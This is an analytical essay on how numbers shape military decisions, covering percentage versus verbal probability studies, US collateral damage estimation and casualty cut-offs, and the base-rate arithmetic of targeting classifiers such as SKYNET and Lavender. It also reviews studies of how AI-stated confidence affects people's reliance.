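Many American officials believe that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers at about the rank of colonel, and on members of the public recruited online. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to aid local forces. Half saw the chances in words such as "likely", and half saw percentages. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

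| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when percentages replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 199 officials | Hostage rescue with middling odds | Down 0.81 |
| 208 other officials | Hostage rescue with middling odds | Down 0.92 |
| The same 208 officials | All scenarios together | Down 0.10, which may be chance |
| 1,458 members of the public | All scenarios together | Down 0.45 |

Percentages also made people more willing to wait. Among the 199 officials, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that percentages make people more willing to act. The evidence that percentages make officials less willing to act is weaker, because the clear effect on their support for acting comes from one version of one scenario.

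That scenario suggests why percentages might have this effect. The analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in the building and "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were. Both judgements sound encouraging. In percentages, the chances were 65 and 80, which multiply to a 52 per cent chance of success, and if the raid failed, the captors would almost certainly kill the hostages. Readers given only the words cannot do this multiplication and may not notice that they need to. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether their participants weighed the risks more carefully or just disliked acting on numbers.

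People who have to produce percentages themselves do less well than those who use words. In a second experiment, the 208 officials and another online group answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who chose from seven verbal expressions of probability. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better.) The officials using percentages were too ready to give answers close to 0 or 100 per cent. Most of the difference came from the weakest forecasters, and among the better half it was too small to distinguish from chance.

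Practice seems to help. The 2018 article that tells the Bay of Pigs story also analyses 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people, each of whom made at least 25 in a year. When Friedman and colleagues rounded these forecasts to match the expressions that intelligence agencies use, they became less accurate, so the exact percentages had contained information. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

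### Percentages from AI systems

Readers still respond to a probability when an AI system supplies it, though not always in a useful way. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Their confidence was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the system's stated certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the advice was correct affected their confidence only about half as much.

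Expressing doubt does not reliably fix this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier research in which hedged answers made people less likely to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate, which means they were rejecting good advice along with bad. Stating confidence as a percentage can fail for a similar reason. In one study it reviews, people could see when the AI had low confidence, but they found those cases difficult too, so their decisions were no better.

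The way an AI system displays uncertainty can discourage people from checking its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing how uncertain a language model was. Marking the uncertainty of individual words or parts of words made people agree with the model more often, without making them better at finding its errors. Another format, which showed uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer, led people to click on fewer links and do fewer web searches. They said they relied more on the AI, including on the uncertainty information it gave. In the 2017 experiment, percentages made officials want more information, but the officials only had to say whether they would wait. The people using the language model had to do the checking themselves, and a detailed display of uncertainty may have seemed like a substitute for it.

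### When a number restrains and when it licenses

The officials in the hostage experiment were in an unusually good position to use a number well. They saw a percentage for each thing that could go wrong, and a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Nobody's career depended on the answer, and the officials were free to wait. There was no rule for which percentage was high enough, so they had to decide for themselves whether the risk was worth taking.

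Most of that can change while the number stays the same. If Kennedy had received the Chiefs' 30 per cent with their list of doubts, it would probably have made him more cautious. But if a standing rule had allowed any operation with at least a 25 per cent chance of success, the same 30 per cent would have been enough to approve the landing, and anyone who opposed it would have had to argue against the rule. If the CIA had also rewarded its planners for getting operations approved, the next estimate might well have been 45 per cent, and no one could have told why from the figure alone.

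The experiment also varied only how participants learned the chances, not how many people would die, so it cannot show that death tolls restrain leaders in the same way. A 48 per cent chance of failure is a reason to hesitate whatever the alternative is. An expected death toll is also a reason to hesitate, but it becomes an argument for going ahead once someone compares it with a higher forecast for the alternative.

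## Civilian casualty limits as permission to strike

Before a planned air strike, US military analysts estimate how many civilians it will harm. For about fifteen years, many commanders compared that estimate with a casualty cut-off value, the limit above which they had to ask someone more senior for approval. How well this works depends on the estimate's accuracy and on whether commanders treat the limit as a reason to ask or as permission to kill up to that many people.

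### From the target to the estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the method in detail. The Joint Chiefs have since replaced this edition, but according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), analysts still learn the same five levels of analysis.

Analysts first check that someone has positively identified the target and that it is a lawful military one. If not, they stop. Otherwise they draw a zone around it and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside. If they find none, they call the estimate "low" and end the analysis. If they find any, they go to the next level and try to shrink the zone by changing the weapon or how it explodes.

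| Level | What the analysts do | What a "low" result requires of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw one zone wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon | Nothing further |
| 2 | Draw a zone for guided weapons in general | A guided weapon |
| 3 | Draw a zone for the particular weapon | That weapon, with a set fuse |
| 4 | Draw a smaller zone that allows for how nearby buildings are constructed | Usually, a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target |
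| 5 | Estimate the number of civilian casualties | Sometimes, an attack only by day or only by night |

A "low" result still leaves civilians at some risk. At the first three levels, the zone ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has just under a 10 per cent chance of being seriously wounded. At the fourth, analysts assume civilians are indoors and consider blast damage to buildings instead.

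Only at the fifth level do they count people. For each building still in the zone, they calculate:

Expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The number of people comes from a regional table, which gives separate figures for homes, schools, shops and other types of building by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. Analysts who have better information about a building, for example from watching it, use that instead. For a guided bomb with a delayed fuse, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the weapon's radius, and 0.25 if the building reaches only into the outer half.

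### One strike worked through

Suppose an enemy unit has its headquarters in a house. The analysts choose a guided bomb that will explode inside it, but a shop and an apartment block are still within the zone. The figures below are invented.

| | Shop | Apartment block |
|---|---|---|
| Total floor area | 1,000 sq ft | 7,200 sq ft |
| Affected area | 80%, or 800 sq ft | 25%, or 1,800 sq ft |
| People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | 5 / 0 | 2 / 6 |
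| Casualty factor | 1 | 0.25 |
| Expected casualties, day / night | 4.0 / 0 | 0.9 / 2.7 |

The totals are 4.9 by day and 2.7 by night, which the analysts round up to 5 and 3. If the cut-off is 3, they call the strike "low" provided it takes place at night, and the commander may approve it. If the cut-off is 2, both totals are too high, and under the 2015 rules the defense secretary or the president must approve the strike, unless they have delegated that authority.

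Small changes in the inputs can reverse this result. If displaced families have moved into the apartments, raising the night density from 6 to 12 people per 1,000 square feet, the night estimate rises to 6. If the density is still 6 but one corner of the block lies in the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor goes from 0.25 to 1 and the night estimate rises to 11.

The figure is an average, so it doesn't show how the risk is distributed. An estimate of 3 could mean a one-in-ten chance of hurting thirty people. The figure also includes the wounded, although officers and journalists often discuss the cut-off as a number of deaths. In an article for the law forum Just Security, writers who have served in military operations describe the estimate as the number of civilians who may be "injured or killed", but then explain a value of 2 as two civilians who may be killed.

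Analysts leave out some dangers. They do not count people walking or driving past unless they can predict their presence, and they assume that the weapon works and that nothing else explodes. They also round the weapon's radius up and use population tables that give maximum densities for each activity, both of which raise the estimate. No one can tell from the method alone whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The Joint Chiefs warned commanders not to mistake the estimates for "ground truth".

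### Where the cut-off came from

The trade newspaper Defense Daily traces the cut-off to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. The crew of an armed drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving his house in Kandahar with four other people. A military lawyer in Florida objected that the four might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Peter Gersten, an air force officer who headed the drone operations cell, was sure the four were bodyguards.

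Some months later, Central Command, the US headquarters for wars in the region, held a conference to agree on civilian casualty limits in advance. According to Gersten, the purpose was to settle the argument with the lawyers. If the limit was six and there were four people around the target, the commander could go ahead. This is one man's recollection, and he plainly resented the lawyers. But it fits Porter's account of why officials adopt numerical rules. The officers wanted a fixed number because other people had begun to question their judgement.

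The number varied widely afterwards. Some of the figures below come from Gregory McNeal, a law professor who studied the method through interviews and official documents.

| Campaign | Reported limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Iraq, about 2005 | Planned strikes expected to cause 30 or more civilian casualties went to the defense secretary or higher | McNeal |
| Afghanistan, about 2010 | Planned strikes expected to cause even one went to the defense secretary or higher | McNeal |
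| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, to late 2016 | Zero for most targets, though officers could ask for more | Defense Daily |

The limit also depended on the target. Gersten, who later helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden but was typically zero for a low-level commander. In late 2016, in the last months of the Obama administration, the military raised the limit for that campaign.

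The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful". However, the Pentagon kept much of the practice after dropping the term. According to an article in Just Security, who may approve a strike still depends on levels of tolerance for civilian casualties in the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force.

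Current practice is harder to establish because the rules of engagement in 2026 are secret. The Joint Targeting School's syllabus includes a three-hour lesson on casualty analysis but does not mention a cut-off value. Defense One (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, promised generals and admirals "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". That suggests more permissive thresholds, but the public does not know what they are or whether they are still numerical.

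### What the law requires

The law of war sets no numerical limit on civilian casualties. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call the attack off if the expected harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts most of its provisions as binding custom.

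"Excessive" has no agreed meaning. In *'Excessive' ambiguity*, Wright (2012) recalls asking three experts at a 2007 training course for US Army lawyers whether there was any consensus on the term. Their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was "unreasonable". Lawyers also disagree about what counts as an advantage. US policy lets a commander include benefits that arise later or from related operations, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty excludes benefits that would appear only in the long term. The US reading therefore makes the same number of civilian deaths easier to justify.

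Scholars also disagree about whose judgement matters. Some look at what the commander honestly believed, and others ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the same information. Wright favours combining the two. The reasonable commander test prevents an officer from excusing a reckless attack by sincerely believing it was worthwhile, but it also protects one who made a careful decision that went badly. According to analysis in Just Security, the legal test is the harm an attacker expected or should have expected, and the actual result is only evidence of whether that expectation was reasonable.

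In the invented strike, the commander may approve striking at night because the estimate of 3 civilian casualties is within the cut-off of 3. But if the unit has moved out and left one clerk behind to burn papers, killing or wounding three civilians to stop the clerk could well be excessive, even though the estimate, the cut-off and the commander's authority are unchanged. If officers in the house are instead directing an attack on a city that will begin at dawn, a daytime strike with 5 expected casualties might be lawful, though it would need higher approval.

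In the last of the five questions that analysts and commanders must answer, the Joint Chiefs ask both whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. The cut-off determines only whether a higher commander must decide.

### How a limit turns into an allowance

A commander with an estimate below the cut-off can easily forget the first part. In *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, Larry Lewis, a researcher who used to lead the Defense Department's work on preventing civilian casualties, told Schifrin that commanders had made some strikes they knew would cause civilian casualties, because the expected number was below the cut-off. Those strikes may have been lawful. But if Lewis is right about the reason, the officers were using the cut-off, which only determined who had to decide, to justify the harm.

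The official vocabulary encourages this. With a cut-off of 30, a strike expected to cause 29 civilian casualties is a "low" collateral damage strike. An officer who hears that word in a briefing may never think about the 29 expected casualties.

A limit can also fail because going over it is too easy. In 2015 and 2016 Gersten sometimes needed a cut-off of 14 or 15 and telephoned General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, in the middle of the night. By Gersten's account, Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best. Perhaps the trouble of waking a general kept Gersten from calling unless he had a very strong case. If so, the limit worked even though Austin never refused, but it did not provide the second opinion it was meant to provide.

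Another weakness is that the limit applies to one strike at a time. If a commander approves 200 strikes, each estimated to cause 3 civilian casualties, the expected total is 600, but a per-strike limit doesn't require anyone to approve that total.

Some advocates for civilians nevertheless regretted the loss of cut-off values. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that the values forced commanders to discuss how much harm was acceptable before a campaign began. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower values led to less harm. Removing the number does not make commanders less willing to accept civilian deaths, and it may mean they never have to say how many they would accept. Whether a limit restrains commanders seems to depend mostly on how low it is and what happens when someone asks to exceed it.

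### Estimates without outcomes

A low casualty limit does little good if the estimates checked against it are wrong. In 2018 Lewis and a co-author wrote in Just Security's *Civilian Casualties* that the estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data", meaning that nobody had systematically compared predicted casualties with actual ones. They left open that some estimates were too high, in which case correcting them would let commanders make strikes they were needlessly avoiding.

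A study for the Joint Staff had called for such a comparison in 2010. In January 2021 the Pentagon still had not made one, according to Defense Daily. Lewis blamed a lack of money and said no one was responsible for the work. A Pentagon spokesman later told the newspaper that it was "generally not practical" to isolate the effect of one estimation tool on civilian casualties, because so many other things influence them. That is a fair objection to measuring how many lives a tool saves, but a poor one to Lewis's proposal, which requires only the estimate for each strike and the best available count of the people the strike harmed.

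There is no public sign that the Pentagon has made the comparison since, and it is now less able to do so. Defense One reported that by August 2026 Hegseth had left only a handful of people in the military's civilian harm programme and taken away almost all of its funding. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) adds that he abolished the "civilian environment teams" and replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Amnesty International says the Defense Department's inspectors general have confirmed that the Pentagon is ignoring laws Congress passed on the subject. New analysts must still score 80 per cent in two examinations, but those test whether they apply the method correctly, so an analyst could get full marks and still produce estimates that are consistently too low.

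The Pentagon bases its data on blast and fragments on weapons tests, computer models and observations in combat. Its figures for how many people are in a building have a much weaker basis. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recalled using old census figures. He also said that the military stopped on-the-ground investigations of its strikes in 2015, so it had little to check its predictions against.

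The best statistics in favour of the method come from *Guest Post*, McNeal's summary of his research for the website Lawfare. Civilian casualties occurred in less than 1 per cent of Central Command's planned operations that followed the method. Of those incidents, 70 per cent happened because the military had misidentified the target and 22 per cent because a weapon malfunctioned. A commander had knowingly accepted civilian harm as proportionate in only 8 per cent. At those rates, 10,000 operations would lead to fewer than 100 incidents, at most 8 of them involving a deliberate choice.

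If these figures are right, analysts who predicted no casualties were nearly always correct, which is an important result. But the figures don't provide the comparison Lewis asked for, because they show how often something went wrong, not how many people died or how many deaths the analysts had expected. They also leave out strikes to support troops under fire, when there is less time to check for civilians, and they depend on the military noticing the people it killed. By the end of 2018 the coalition against Islamic State had acknowledged 1,139 civilian deaths in a campaign of more than 31,000 air strikes. Lewis thought this was probably an undercount, largely because aerial video does not show who is inside a building before a strike or under the rubble after it.

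In McNeal's breakdown, misidentification and malfunction caused 92 per cent of the incidents, and the formula covers neither. The Joint Chiefs noted in 2015 that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

In December 2021 The New York Times published Azmat Khan's review of hidden Pentagon records on air strikes and civilian deaths, which the paper said revealed "patterns of failure". In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) cite the review on secondary explosions, which often harm civilians, and on how rarely officials are held accountable for fatal mistakes. They say analysts account for secondary explosions in their estimates, but under the 2015 instruction analysts did not, because the Joint Chiefs considered such explosions too hard to predict.

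### The house in Mosul

One of the worst incidents of the campaign took place in west Mosul on 17 March 2017. Two Islamic State snipers were firing from the second floor of a building at Iraqi troops within 65 metres of it. An American aircraft dropped a single guided bomb with a delayed fuse, which killed the snipers and, according to the Pentagon's investigation, set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. The strike killed 105 civilians, nearly all of them inside the building.

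Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, did not know they were there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. His staff made no informal damage estimate just before the strike, partly because the troops were in immediate danger and partly because earlier observation had suggested civilians were unlikely to be there. Other information available before the strike conflicted on how high the risk was. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that Richardson would not have approved the strike if he had known.

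An estimate would probably not have prevented the deaths. If the analysts had believed the building was empty, they would have entered zero. If they had used a population table, even a density of 10 people per 1,000 square feet would have produced an estimate of 100 casualties only if the building had 10,000 square feet and everyone inside was harmed. The tables describe normal occupancy, but these people were sheltering from a battle. A cut-off of zero would not have helped either, because a false estimate of zero would have met it.

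Legal proportionality depends on expected harm, so a commander who expects no civilian deaths has nothing to weigh against the military advantage. To guard against this, the law also considers what he should have known. John Emery, a scholar who has written about these estimates, told Defense Daily that the Americans were negligent because they assumed away a risk that anyone fighting in a crowded city could foresee. Richardson's defenders can answer that Iraqi soldiers were under fire and that he had some evidence the building was empty. But that evidence was two days old in a city where people were moving to escape the fighting, and he could not have judged from the estimate how far to trust it.

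A casualty cut-off has the same gap when the target itself is wrong. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that US strikes in early 2026 hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including 120 children. The school stood next to an Iranian military base. The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* pointed out that if the attackers had mistaken the school for a military building, the important question was how strict their rules for verifying targets were. In that case, a cut-off would have been irrelevant, because the analysts would have counted the civilians near the school but not the children in it.

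### Whether strict standards save lives

Some rules do require commanders to consider how sure they are. In May 2013 President Obama announced that drone strikes outside active war zones needed "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. Officials also had to be nearly certain that they had the right target, and to establish that the person posed a continuing and imminent threat and could not feasibly be captured. An estimate of zero civilian casualties would satisfy a cut-off of zero, but the near-certainty rule also required officials to judge how good the evidence for that estimate was.

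Raman and colleagues tried to measure the rule's effect in Pakistan. They used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of US drone strikes there from 2002 to 2019, and took the midpoint between the lowest and highest reported number of civilian deaths. They fitted one trend line to the months before the rule took effect and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines at that date. They reasoned that technology and tactics usually improve gradually, so a sudden fall in deaths is more likely to come from the rule.

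The rule reduced civilian deaths by an estimated 12 a month. The monthly average fell from 11.9 before the rule to 1.7 after it, and the average share of the dead who were combatants rose from 69 to 95 per cent. The rule prevented about 320 civilian deaths in total, according to a simulation of later strikes under the old standard.

The fall in deaths is large, but the evidence that the rule caused it is weaker. The researchers dated the rule to July 2011, almost two years before Obama's speech. Officials had told them that the government began applying the rule around then, and a search of the casualty data found a sudden change around the same time. Choosing a date partly because deaths fell then makes the analysis more likely to find a fall. Other things were also changing in Pakistan, where US forces had killed bin Laden two months earlier, and the researchers had no suitable comparison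 country to show what would have happened without the rule.

The estimate also depends on the researchers' statistical choices, ranging from 8.5 to 12.6 fewer deaths a month. With the most cautious calculation of the margin of error, neither version of the model gives a statistically significant result. The researchers found no sudden drop when they looked at individual strikes instead of monthly totals.

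Part of the fall in civilian deaths came from fewer strikes. The paper's table shows about 5.2 strikes a month before July 2011 and 3.2 afterwards, while civilian deaths per strike fell from 2.3 to 0.5. (The table covers 430 strikes, although the text mentions only 351.) At the old rate of deaths per strike, the drop in strikes alone would have cut the monthly toll from 11.9 to about 7.3. Fewer deaths per strike account for the rest, a little more than half of the total fall. A rule that makes officials abandon doubtful strikes could well cause both changes, so the drop in strikes is not evidence against the rule's effect.

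Evidence from Afghanistan supports the same conclusion. From mid-2009 the international force there gave its troops stricter guidance, trained them better and began to keep reliable records of the civilians it harmed. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), which Lewis wrote for the Joint Staff, found that civilian casualties fell, as did the average number per air strike that harmed civilians. Because the force made several changes at once, the study can't show how much the guidance alone achieved. But it suggests that tracking casualties was important, because commanders could see what was causing them and change their orders.

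The strongest objection is that restraint leads to deaths elsewhere. David Deptula, a retired air force general, argued in Defense Daily that the zero limit gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war* quotes a supporter of Hegseth's approach in Iran who thinks it good to "constrain the warfighter as little as possible". Deptula's argument has the same form as Newman's about Japanese-occupied Asia and requires the same kind of evidence, but he gave no figures for how much longer the limit made the campaign or how many people died in that extra time.

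The evidence is mixed on whether stricter standards endanger soldiers. In Afghanistan, Lewis found no apparent harm to the mission and no apparent increase in casualties among friendly forces. Raman and colleagues, who favour strict standards, cite research which found that a proposed medal for "courageous restraint" there saved civilians, but that more American troops became casualties. These findings come from counter-insurgencies, in which commanders could often wait. The officers in Mosul had soldiers under fire 65 metres from the target, so a stricter standard would have meant leaving those soldiers exposed for longer or finding another way to stop the snipers.

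## Machine scores that mark people as targets

A collateral damage estimate covers the people around a target and is based on the assumption that the target was correctly identified. In McNeal's figures for US operations, misidentified targets caused 70 per cent of the incidents that harmed civilians. Some armed forces now use software to search a whole population for possible combatants, so the decision about whom to attack can also start with a numerical score.

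### How data become a score

A classifier is a program that sorts people or things into groups. To build one, developers collect data on people whose group they believe they know, say 1,000 combatants and 10,000 civilians. The program finds which features are more common among the combatants, combines them into a formula, and uses it to score everyone else.

The features can be quite ordinary. AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a copy of an investigation by the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, describes a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. His examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls such signs proxy features because they only correlate with what makes someone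 a lawful target, such as membership of an armed group. A uniform is also a proxy, but usually a far more reliable one.

Several weak proxies can together provide strong evidence. Suppose 3 per cent of adults are combatants, so the odds that an adult is a combatant are 3 to 97. If 60 per cent of combatants change phones often but only 10 per cent of civilians do, changing phones often multiplies those odds by six. They become 18 to 97, a probability of 16 per cent. A second feature of the same strength raises the probability to 53 per cent, and a third to 87 per cent.

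This calculation assumes that the features are independent, meaning that civilians who show one are no more likely than other civilians to show the next. War can easily make that assumption false. A family that loses its home may change its address and its phones in the same week, and a formula based on peacetime data would count the two changes as separate evidence even though they have the same cause.

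If developers label civil defence workers as combatants, the program will look for more people who live like civil defence workers. The program also needs good examples of civilians. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) cites a 2021 assessment which found that the Israeli army lacked data to train its algorithms on what is not a target.

### How a threshold makes a list

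A score becomes a list when somebody chooses a threshold and the program flags everyone above it. In an example of Wolf's, 99 per cent of people who show every proxy feature are combatants, but only half of all combatants show every feature. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are combatants. If the threshold were set to flag only people who show every feature, the list would contain 15,000 combatants and about 150 civilians, and would miss the other 15,000 combatants.

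Suppose a commander lowers the threshold until the system finds 90 per cent of the combatants, and at that threshold it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 970,000 civilians, or 9,700 people. The second column below shows the results if it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians instead.

| | 1% of civilians wrongly flagged | 5% of civilians wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 27,000 | 27,000 |
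| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 48,500 |
| Total flagged | 36,700 | 75,500 |
| Civilians as a share of the list | 26% | 64% |

The shares are this high because the base rate, the proportion of combatants in the whole population, is low. At 3 per cent, civilians outnumber combatants by 32 to 1, so even a small error rate among civilians produces many errors. If 30 per cent of the adults were combatants, only 2.5 per cent of the people listed by the system in the first column would be civilians.

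The people added by lowering the threshold are also more likely to be civilians than the list's average suggests. Lowering it from Wolf's strict level added 12,000 combatants and about 9,550 civilians, so 44 per cent of the newly flagged people were civilians. An officer who knows only that 26 per cent of the whole list is wrong will be far too confident about the people near the bottom.

### Three meanings of "90 per cent accurate"

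An official who hears that a system is 90 per cent accurate could reasonably take that to mean at least three different things. These meanings have very different consequences, even for the same territory and a system that finds 27,000 of the 30,000 combatants.

| What "90 per cent accurate" may mean | Civilians on the list |
|---|---|
| The system finds 90% of the combatants | Any number, since the figure does not cover civilians |
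| 90% of the people on the list are combatants | 3,000 |
| The system classifies 90% of all adults correctly | 97,000 |

In the last case, 78 per cent of the people on the list are civilians. A program that flagged nobody would be 97 per cent accurate by that measure, because it would be right about every civilian.

Someone deciding whether to attack the people on a list most needs to know what share of them are combatants. For that share to reach 90 per cent, this system could wrongly flag only about 0.3 per cent of civilians. Specialists confuse these two measures too. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the share of non-targets whom a system wrongly flags, but in his examples he uses it for the share of flagged people who are not targets. In the table of flagged adults above, the first rate is 1 per cent and the second is 26 per cent.

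The US National Security Agency faced the same problem with SKYNET, a program for finding al-Qaeda couriers from phone records in Pakistan. Slides that The Intercept published in 2015 describe data on 55 million phone users. With settings that missed half of the known couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of other people, and a later version 0.008 per cent. Among 55 million users, those rates would produce about 99,000 and 4,400 false matches. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the later version would have flagged nearly 5,000 people, of whom 500 were couriers.

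One of the high scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work involved travelling to meet militants. The statistician Patrick Ball objected that the agency had too few known couriers to train and test such a program properly. But the slides do not show that anyone was killed because of a score, and a list that is 90 per cent wrong can still be useful for choosing whom to investigate further.

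### What is known about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system the Israeli army (IDF) used in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The investigation relies mainly on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The IDF (2024) disputes their account in a statement last updated in October 2026.

| Point | The anonymous officers | The army |
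|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence in a database |
| Number of people marked | As many as 37,000, most of them junior | Denies that it has such a kill list |
| Human review | About 20 seconds for a junior target, to check that the person was male | An analyst examines each target independently and an authorised officer approves it |
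| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior target | 15 or 20, and for a time 5 | No fixed number; officers assess each strike individually |

Two of the sources gave the limits of 15 and 20. Officers said that in strikes on senior commanders, the army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths, and in one strike about 300. If the army had used the full allowance of 15 for each of the 37,000, it would have killed 555,000 civilians, about a quarter of Gaza's population. Like the American cut-off values, the allowance applied to each strike separately, so it did little to limit total deaths.

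The investigators obtained the slides and a recording of a private lecture that supports part of the officers' account. In the lecture, given in 2023, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that learned the features of known militants and rated other Palestinians by how similar they were. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial to the Guardian that it used any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But the lecture concerned an operation in May 2021, so it does not show how officers used such a system in 2023.

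The army's statement largely describes its rules, while the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate if officers broke the rules. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* defends the procedure by arguing that officers use these systems only early on, and that corroboration and review by legal advisers follow. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and says the dispute is about what happens after the machine's initial screening. According to Andersin, an Israeli official said in 2023 that automation had cut hours of work on a target to minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". That is much longer than 20 seconds, though the official was speaking before the war.

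Later press coverage adds less confirmation than its volume suggests. Ynetnews took its report of the accuracy check from the Guardian, and the magazines had shared their sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The officers disagree about timing. By one account, approval for automatic use of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. But an officer the magazines call E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said the tracking of tens of thousands of people began weeks later. It is therefore unknown how many of the 37,000 the army attacked because of their score.

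### What the sample check measured

The officers said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that the system was right in about 90 per cent of cases. This is the most useful of the three kinds of accuracy because the sample came from people the system had flagged. The sample was also large enough, since the result from a random sample of 300 people would normally be within about 3.5 percentage points of the true figure for the whole list.

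Andersin multiplies the 10 per cent error rate by the 37,000 people marked and concludes that 3,700 people would have been unlawfully targeted, assuming the army attacked everyone marked. Her calculation also assumes that the error rate in the sample applied to the list at its largest, which is doubtful. An officer called B. said that the 37,000 was a peak, and that the army attacked at a lower threshold when it ran short of targets. People added by a lower threshold are more likely to be civilians, so a check made at a higher threshold would understate the error rate. B. also said that a broader definition of targets at times included police officers and civil defence staff.

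The result of the check also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. The investigation describes the check as one of "affiliation with Hamas", which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. One source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified targets.

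Inkstick's *The Era of AI-Generated War Crimes* notes that American and Israeli intelligence estimated before the war that Hamas had 25,000 to 30,000 militants. Even if all of them were on Lavender's list of 37,000 people, 7,000 to 12,000 of the people listed (19 to 32 per cent) would not have been Hamas militants. Several thousand of these could have been members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that Lavender was also supposed to find, and the estimates may have been too low. The comparison doesn't refute the 90 per cent figure, but it is a reason to want the records of the check, which the army has not published.

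### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. Article 50 adds that a person must be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Neither article gives a maximum error rate.

Much of the debate about AI and this duty has concerned the officer who approves a target, but Wolf argues that the duty starts much earlier, because a mistake at any stage can kill civilians. Someone must decide which groups are lawful targets, choose a method of finding their members, select the features and the threshold, approve the individual names, and locate the right people. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If 90 per cent of the people on a list are militants, and the army finds the right person nine times in ten, only 81 of every 100 strikes are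 aimed at a militant who is there.

In Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when the civilian lives it saves outweigh the military disadvantage it causes, such as slower operations or combatants who escape. Halving an error rate of two in ten spares one civilian for every ten people on the list, while halving a rate of one in a hundred spares one for every two hundred. An army might therefore have to accept the same disadvantage in the first case but not in the second. Wolf treats measuring the system's error rate as the first precaution because an army needs it to make this comparison. His test still relies heavily on the army's judgment, since the army usually makes its own estimate of the military disadvantage.

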